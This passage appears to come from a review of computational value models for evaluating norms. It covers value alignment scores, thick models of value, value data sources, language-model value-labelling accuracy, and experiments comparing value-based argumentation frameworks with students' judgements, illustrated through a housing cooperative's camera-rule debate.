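In their border-control example, a society prefers free movement to safety. One norm lets everyone cross the border freely, which is incompatible with duties to show a passport, pass a security check and fill in a customs form. Suppose free movement has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, and we count only the values that each norm promotes. Free crossing then scores 2, while the three safety duties together score 3, so the duties outscore free crossing even though the society considers safety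 less important.

The 2020 method avoids this by using rankings instead of numbers. The decision-maker specifies which values each norm promotes, and the method ranks the norms by those values. It then ranks sets of norms so that a norm supporting a higher value takes priority over any number of norms that support only lower ones. In the border example, it selects free crossing. But it brings back the original problem, because a small gain in the top value again outweighs any loss in the others.

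### Alignment as preference over outcomes

The ratings in the garbage example depend on how praiseworthy it is to perform or skip an action. They don't reflect how people respond to the norm, which matters when a revision permits cameras but doesn't require anyone to install one. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) instead evaluates a norm by the states it leads to.

They treat a value as a graded preference between states. Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 for how much a person prefers state s′ to state s with respect to one value. The degree to which a norm n is aligned with that value is

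Algn(n) = Σ Prf(s, s′) / T

where the sum covers every step from a state s to the next state s′ on every path that is possible under the norm, and T is the total number of steps. Alignment is therefore the average change per step. If there are too many paths to check, the method uses a random sample.

Sierra and colleagues also define the relative alignment of two norms as the difference between their scores. Suppose the camera revision has two possible paths, each with two steps. On one path, a household installs a camera, which a neighbour rates at −0.6 for privacy, and then nothing changes. On the other, nothing changes at either step. The revision's score is the average over the four steps, −0.6 / 4 = −0.15. If nothing changes under the ban, the ban scores 0, so the revision's alignment with privacy relative to the ban is −0.15.

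This definition gives both paths equal weight. If a household were certain to install a camera, only the first path would count and the result would be −0.3. Sierra and colleagues recognise that some paths are more likely than others and suggest using probabilities where they are known. The cooperative would therefore need to estimate how many households want cameras before it could learn much from the result.

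To reach an overall verdict, the cooperative would have to combine the results for privacy and safety, for example by averaging them. That assumes the two share a scale, so that 0.15 of privacy is worth as much as 0.15 of safety. Sierra and colleagues admit in a footnote that judging values by consequences "eventually commits to commensurable values", meaning values that people can measure against one another.

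A strict ordering of values implies a trade-off between them, as numerical weights do, but an extreme one, because no gain in a lower value can make up for any loss in a higher one. Some members may find it absurd to put a number on privacy, but members who accept a slightly smaller gain in safety for much more privacy already make finer comparisons than a strict ordering allows.

The cooperative can use scores without basing its decision on them alone. In the earlier example, the revision without masking has a positive total only if its rating for safety exceeds 0.425. The member can consider whether cameras would improve safety by that much, which is easier to discuss than whether 0.3 is the right number. If small changes to the weights reverse the result, the cooperative should treat that member's verdict as uncertain.

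### Values that change through reflection

Members of a cooperative may change their values during a meeting, because they learn something that alters their ranking or come to understand one of the values differently. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* allows the meaning of values, their order and the list itself to change, after which the agents negotiate new norms. But it relies on a human designer to make those changes, while members of a cooperative would make them for themselves, often halfway through the discussion.

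*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that orderings and scores are the wrong way to model values. An ordering records that a person puts one thing above another, but not why. In the paper's example, one person defends free speech because it helps people find the truth and deliberate democratically, while another wants to limit harmful speech because they put dignity and safety first. The two could debate their positions and perhaps reconcile them, but recording only their opposite rankings makes the disagreement look like a difference in taste. Orderings also can't distinguish a considered priority from one that comes from habit or social pressure.

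They add that values may support one another. Integrity may require both honesty and courage, for example, so it makes little sense to rank the three as if they were independent. Morgan and Wyner make a related point about preferences in general. Someone who prefers apples to oranges may do so because of the taste, so taste is the more important value. Similarly, a member of the cooperative may care about affordability because a higher fee could force them to move out. That member ultimately wants a secure home, which supporters of the cameras say they want too.

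Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which represent the reasons behind values and the connections between them. These models should also help identify when a change in someone's values is an improvement. A new value might correct an error in an old one, or explain when each of two conflicting values should take priority. If honesty conflicts with tact, for instance, respect for the other person may explain when to be frank and when to be gentle.

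One existing method uses a language model to interview people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. In interviews about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion, the aim was to get past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to criteria such as whether the words are kind or supportive.

For the cooperative, such an interview might reveal that both sides want to feel at ease at home, though supporters of cameras worry about burglars and opponents worry about being watched. This shared value would explain why filming one's own doorstep is acceptable but filming a neighbour's is not, and so would lead directly to the masking amendment. It would be less useful for reaching a verdict on the original revision, because if the arguments for and against it both promote this same value, no ordering of values can decide between them.

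A defender of simple labels could reply that the criticism applies less to argumentation than to systems that record only preferences, because an argumentation framework can include the reasons for and against free speech as arguments. This still doesn't explain why a member ranks one value above another. Sadowski and Chudziak mention extended frameworks, developed by Modgil, in which people can argue about preferences within the framework.

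Labels are also easy to inspect. A member can see that the check ranked their privacy above their safety, and object if this is wrong. A richer model would be harder to correct, and somebody would have to decide which changes in values count as improvements. Edelman and colleagues want to leave people free to choose their own values, but their approach still requires a position on what can count as a value. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, so the cooperative couldn't simply adopt one.

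Simple labels are therefore good enough for the check itself, as long as the cooperative doesn't treat the rankings as final. It could ask members to rank their values before and after the discussion, and ask those who changed their rankings to explain why. If a member ranks privacy higher after learning how long the recordings would be kept, the cooperative should use the new ranking. If the member changed it because a neighbour was watching, the cooperative should ask again in private.

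## Where value data come from and whether the model matches people's judgements

The cooperative can ask its members how they rank their values. A city that wants to revise a parking rule can't question every resident at length, so it has to estimate their priorities from other evidence. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which researchers estimate each person's preferences from decisions, texts or conversations and then combine the estimates. Direct questions also have limits because, as Ajmeri and colleagues point out, people may not know what they prefer until they have to act on it.

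### Surveys

Researchers can use a survey to ask thousands of people how much they care about each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the World Values Survey as evidence that people in different countries weigh values differently. But the paper assumes that the members of a society share an understanding of what each value means in practice, and a survey of priorities can't confirm that.

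Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues give an example in which four friends choose between driving their own car and sharing one. One of them cares most about safety and rates sharing as safer because he thinks he drives badly. Somebody who cares just as much about safety but trusts their own driving might prefer to drive their own car. A survey that measured only how much safety matters to each person would record the same answer for both.

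### Past decisions and court cases

Past decisions show what people chose when values conflicted. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest court cases as one source, because a judge's decision often puts one value above another. A program called AGATHA, for example, builds a theory, including an ordering of values, to explain a set of cases, and keeps revising it to explain more of them. Bench-Capon and Modgil also suggest fables and parables, whose authors meant to recommend particular priorities.

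They don't propose machine learning for this, because it finds rules that hold across many cases, while a single high court decision can establish an exception. That is a good reason in law, where one ruling can bind later courts. But rulings show how judges rank values, and the population may rank them differently. Similarly, the cooperative's past decisions might mostly reflect the priorities of whoever sat on its committee.

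A record of decisions also rarely identifies a single ordering of values. Suppose the cooperative's members vote on the camera revision twice, before and after they learn of the grant. If they all reason as a value-based framework predicts, the six orderings of safety, privacy and affordability produce only three voting records.

| Vote without the grant | Vote with the grant | Orderings that fit |
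|---|---|---|
| For | For | Both orderings that put safety first |
| Against | For | Affordability, safety, privacy |
| Against | Against | All three that rank privacy above safety |
| For | Against | None |

A member who votes against the revision both times may have any of three value orderings. Another vote would narrow these down only if members with different orderings voted differently. For example, the members could vote on a version with the masking requirement but without the grant. Of the members with these three orderings, only those who rank privacy first, safety second and affordability third would support it.

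Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2024), in *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation*, present an algorithm that lists every set of preferences between arguments that could explain why someone accepts a given set of arguments. If an accepted argument is attacked and no other accepted argument defends it, the person must prefer it to its attacker. If another accepted argument does defend it, the person may prefer either one or neither. In the camera case, once the grant has answered the objection about fees, a member who accepts the safety argument may rank safety above or below affordability. The number of possible explanations grows exponentially with the number of arguments, so Mahesar and colleagues also offer a faster approximate method.

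### Choices and written reasons

Researchers can also infer values from choices people make in a study or consultation. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses the choices of 388 Swiss rail travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were saving time, saving money and comfort. A single set of weights for everyone reproduced 80.7% of the average traveller's choices. Dividing the travellers into three groups with separate weights raised this to 84.5%.

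The single set of weights put almost everything on comfort, probably more because of how comfort was defined than because of what the travellers valued. A route counted as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of the comparisons, neither route was better on both measures, so the model could rank either one as more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it ranked these routes in whatever way fitted the travellers' choices. A model can therefore predict choices well even if its "comfort" isn't what people mean by the word.

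The three groups are more believable. The model had no data on why people were travelling, yet business travellers were overrepresented in the group that cared most about time, and shoppers in the group that cared most about cost.

Written reasons can help to explain a choice. As Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, a household may install solar panels for sustainability, to save money, for both reasons or for neither. They used the same Dutch energy consultation as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six options and 876 of them also gave written reasons. Annotators marked the values that each reason mentioned, and the study used the five most common values.

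The points alone gave poor estimates of how people ranked their values. A value's score was the number of points a person gave to the options it supported. Cost-effectiveness supported all six options, so it scored 100 and came top whatever a person chose. Leadership (someone taking charge of the energy transition) came joint last on average, but it came first when the researchers counted how often people mentioned each value in their reasons. On average, a person's two rankings differed by the equivalent of four reversed pairs of values out of ten.

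Liscio and colleagues then combined the two sources, giving priority to the written reasons where they conflicted. They checked the results against the judgements of two human evaluators, using only the comparisons on which both evaluators agreed. The combined method matched these judgements 2.64 times as often as the points alone did, and the reasons alone did nearly as well. But the evaluators agreed on only 45% of the comparisons they both made, so their judgements are a weak standard. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that the best test would be to ask the participants themselves.

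### How well language models label values

Someone also has to decide which value each argument promotes, and a language model could do this for thousands of submissions. *EAVIT* (2025) traces the task to a 2022 dataset of about 5,000 items in which people labelled the values behind arguments. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) studies political texts and predicts each of 19 values separately, so a passage can express several values or none.

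In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of Schwartz's ten values each text expressed most clearly. The 20 models that answered reliably chose the reference value 68.3% of the time on average, and the best, Gemma-4-26B, chose it 85.9% of the time. The reference value was among a model's top three choices in 89.2% of cases.

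People find the task hard too. The two human annotators who labelled each text chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. Individual annotators matched the reference labels 78.1% of the time. The best model scored higher, but it may have had an advantage because two other language models had set the reference labels.

The test was probably easier than labelling real submissions. Chetvergov and colleagues used only texts on which the two reference models agreed, about a third of those both had processed, and chose the highest-scoring ones. Most of the texts also came from collections of sensitive or inappropriate messages, so the results may not carry over to arguments about a norm. But the top-scoring models were open and of modest size, so the strongest current systems may do better.

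Many of the errors went mostly one way. The models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) as benevolence (the welfare of people close to us), but made the reverse mistake in only 2.9% of cases. They also tended to mislabel security as power, treating attempts to protect people as attempts to control them.

### How errors affect the verdict

Random errors matter most when few people vote. Suppose 12 of the cooperative's 20 households support the camera revision and 8 oppose it, and the estimate of each household's verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, which is close to the error rate for individual choices in the Swiss study. The estimated count would then fail to show a majority for the revision about a third of the time. With 2,000 households and the same split, estimated support would be about 56% instead of 60%, but it would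 almost certainly still show a majority.

Adding participants doesn't cancel out errors that all go in the same direction. If a language model labelled the safety argument for cameras as an argument for power, that label would apply to every member. Anyone who ranked safety first, privacy second and power last would then count as an opponent of cameras when they should count as a supporter.

Such mistakes are likely even in a small dispute. The claim about the grant is a matter of fact, so only three of the cooperative's arguments need a value label. If a model had a 68.3% chance of labelling each one correctly, independently of the others, it would get all three right only 32% of the time. At the best model's accuracy of 85.9%, it would do so 63% of the time. The cooperative could use a model to suggest three possible values for each argument and let the members choose.

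Labelling errors also affect estimates of how people rank their values. In the Dutch study, a model that labelled the written reasons scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels. Using such a model's labels instead of the human ones reversed, on average, slightly less than one pair of values out of ten in a participant's ranking. That probably understates the problem, because the model had seen those texts in training. In the camera case with the grant, a single reversed pair changes a member's verdict only if the pair is safety and privacy.

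### Predicting which arguments people accept

Good data would not be enough if people didn't evaluate arguments as the framework does. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments on whether they do, with students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, who had no background in logic or argumentation theory.

The first two experiments, with 64 and 62 students, used the dispute about a diabetic who takes another person's insulin. The diabetic was called Martina in this version, and the students considered four arguments:

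- Martina may take Carla's insulin because her life depends on it.
- She may not, because this would infringe Carla's property.
- She may take it if she replaces it afterwards.
- She may take it without replacing it, because she could do so to save her life even if she were too poor to pay.

The students said which arguments won, which values each argument promoted and how important those values were. In the first experiment, they also said whether one argument in a pair defeated the other. The third experiment, with 56 students, used two arguments about a criminal trial.

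The researchers used the students' answers to predict which arguments each would accept. They compared the value-based framework with two simpler models, one that used only how the student ranked the value an argument promoted, and one that used only the conflicts between arguments.

| Experiment | Value-based framework | Value preference alone | Conflicts alone | Same guess for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
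| 1 | 69.6% | 71.9% | 66.4% | 75% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 62.9% | 68.5% | 74% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 59.8% | 44.6% | 59% |

In the first experiment, the framework did slightly worse than value preference alone, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap (65.3–73.9% and 69.1–74.6%). The framework did better in the second, though its figure covers only the 45 students who linked each argument to at most one value. Students in that experiment also rated each value separately instead of comparing them, which may have made value preference harder to measure. In the third experiment, only value preference did better than chance.

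The last column is calculated from the paper's acceptance rates and does not appear in the paper itself. It shows how often we would be right if we predicted that every student accepted the arguments most students accepted and rejected the rest. These predictions rely on already knowing how most students answered, but they were about as accurate as the best model in the third experiment and more accurate than all of the models in the other two. The models therefore explain little about why one student accepted an argument that another rejected.

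### Disagreement over labels

Bench-Capon had linked the argument about replacing the insulin to property. In the first experiment, only one student linked it to property alone, while 38% linked it to life, 31% to both values and 30% to neither. Students agreed much more about arguments in which the value was explicit. For example, 94% linked the objection about Carla's property to property alone.

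The way researchers ask about values affects the answers too. In the first experiment, only 11% linked the argument about being too poor to pay with the value of life alone, and 73% gave no answer. In the second experiment, students ticked values in a table instead of choosing from a list of combinations, and 69% linked the argument with life alone. A framework that allows several values per argument could represent students who chose more than one, but researchers would still need to know which values each student meant.

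Some students also relied on arguments missing from the model. In the second experiment, 31% added an argument or comment, often to object that Martina must replace the insulin. Several pointed out that Carla might need the insulin to stay alive. The cooperative could ask members for missing arguments before it evaluates anything.

### An argument every audience should accept

The third experiment tested what happens when somebody rejects an objection because it promotes a less important value. One argument was that X should be convicted because the evidence shows that X committed the crime. The objection was that the police had obtained the evidence illegally, so it can't be used to convict X. Nothing attacks the objection, so under the framework every audience must accept it. A person who values evidence more than legality should accept the argument for conviction too.

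The largest group of students, 45%, accepted only the argument for conviction. Just 27% accepted only the reply, and 14% accepted both.

The researchers' rival hypothesis was that two arguments still conflict after an attack fails, so people who keep the attacked argument reject its attacker. They compared this hypothesis with the framework using 27 students who had linked the arguments to evidence and legality as expected and did not rank legality above evidence. The framework correctly predicted the judgements of 22% of these students, and the rival hypothesis correctly predicted those of 85%.

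The comparison favours the rival, because the 85% includes anyone who accepted at most one argument. The researchers' stated hypothesis is more specific. It predicts that students who ranked evidence higher will accept only the argument for conviction, and that those who ranked the values equally will accept only the reply. It was right about 13 of the 27, or 48%, still more than twice the framework's rate. Of the ten students who ranked evidence higher, eight accepted only the argument for conviction and one accepted both.

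Making opposing decisions attack each other, as in the cooperative's framework, avoids this problem for the main arguments about cameras, but not for objections to the use of evidence. Suppose the four households that already use cameras show that the cameras have deterred burglars, and someone objects that recordings made in breach of the ban shouldn't count. A member who cares more about safety than about compliance would probably reject the objection, but the framework would list it among the arguments that member accepts.

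Dung's idea that an argument becomes acceptable again once another argument defeats its attacker has more support. In an earlier experiment described in the paper, Rahwan and colleagues found that people accept such an argument again, but less strongly than before the attack. The cooperative's members might likewise remain a little less convinced by the safety argument after the argument about the grant defeats the objection about fees.

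### Framing effects

In the fourth experiment, 74 students saw two versions of another trial. In one version, the first argument was that X should be acquitted because a piece of evidence showed that X wasn't responsible. The second was that further evidence, taken together with the first piece, showed that X was responsible. The third was that the further evidence was illegal and couldn't be used to convict X. The other version had the same structure but swapped guilt and innocence.

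The framework did not predict any student's exact set of accepted arguments. An exact match was unlikely because the framework always predicted at least two arguments, while the form listed the arguments individually and most students seem to have chosen just one. Under an easier test, which required only that a student choose any argument from the predicted set, the framework was right about 35% of the time. Predictions based on value preference alone were right 77% of the time among students who saw the acquittal version first and 64% of the time among the others.

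About a fifth of the students changed how they ranked evidence against legality between the two versions. Most of these changes were between a tie and a preference, and they tended to favour whichever argument was more lenient to the accused. The numbers are small (15 students in all), and the arguments students accepted showed no statistically significant difference between the versions. Still, the cooperative should word its question carefully, because members may rank privacy differently when asked whether to "allow cameras" than when asked whether to "keep the ban". It could put each wording to half the members and compare the answers.

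All four experiments had small samples of university students from one city, and most students in the first were between 18 and 20. The students judged only two kinds of dispute, and nothing in their own lives depended on the answer. People deciding on a rule for their own corridor might think harder about the arguments, or be more biased. The researchers acknowledge that the word "attack" may also have confused some students. The results are therefore a good reason to test the framework on the cooperative's members, but they don't provide error rates that the cooperative could apply to them.

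### Whether the framework has to match people

A defender of the framework could reply that it prescribes how people should reason rather than describing how they do, and that people's logical mistakes don't make logic wrong. The researchers accept this reply and say the framework can still represent an ideal audience that sets aside its biases and any unstated arguments.

The reply covers the reasoning from a member's values to a verdict, but not the information that reasoning uses. This information consists of facts about the member, such as how they rank privacy and which value they think an argument promotes. If the cooperative gets these facts wrong, correct reasoning does not ensure that the verdict is the one the member would reach.

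People may also depart from the framework for good reasons. The students who pointed out that Carla might need her own insulin had noticed something important that the model left out. In the third experiment, somebody who thinks the evidence matters more than how the police obtained it has good reason to reject the claim that nobody may use that evidence. Under the framework, that person would have to accept both the conviction and the claim that the evidence can't support it. The students' judgement seems more sensible than the theory, which is a reason to change the theory as a standard for good reasoning as well as a description of how people reason. The researchers suggest either reversing a failed attack or treating such conflicts as mutual.

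Other departures look more like mistakes. A student who ranks legality higher when it helps the accused and lower when it doesn't might want to reconsider after seeing both answers side by side. But the student might instead believe that wrongly convicting someone is worse than wrongly acquitting them, in which case the model needs another value.

The cooperative can often find out why the model's verdict differs from a member's judgement by showing the member the verdict and the arguments behind it. The member may be able to point to a wrong label, a wrong ranking or a missing argument, which the cooperative can correct before running the check again. If the member accepts every step and still rejects the verdict, the cooperative can report the conflict, but it shouldn't count the verdict as that member's view.
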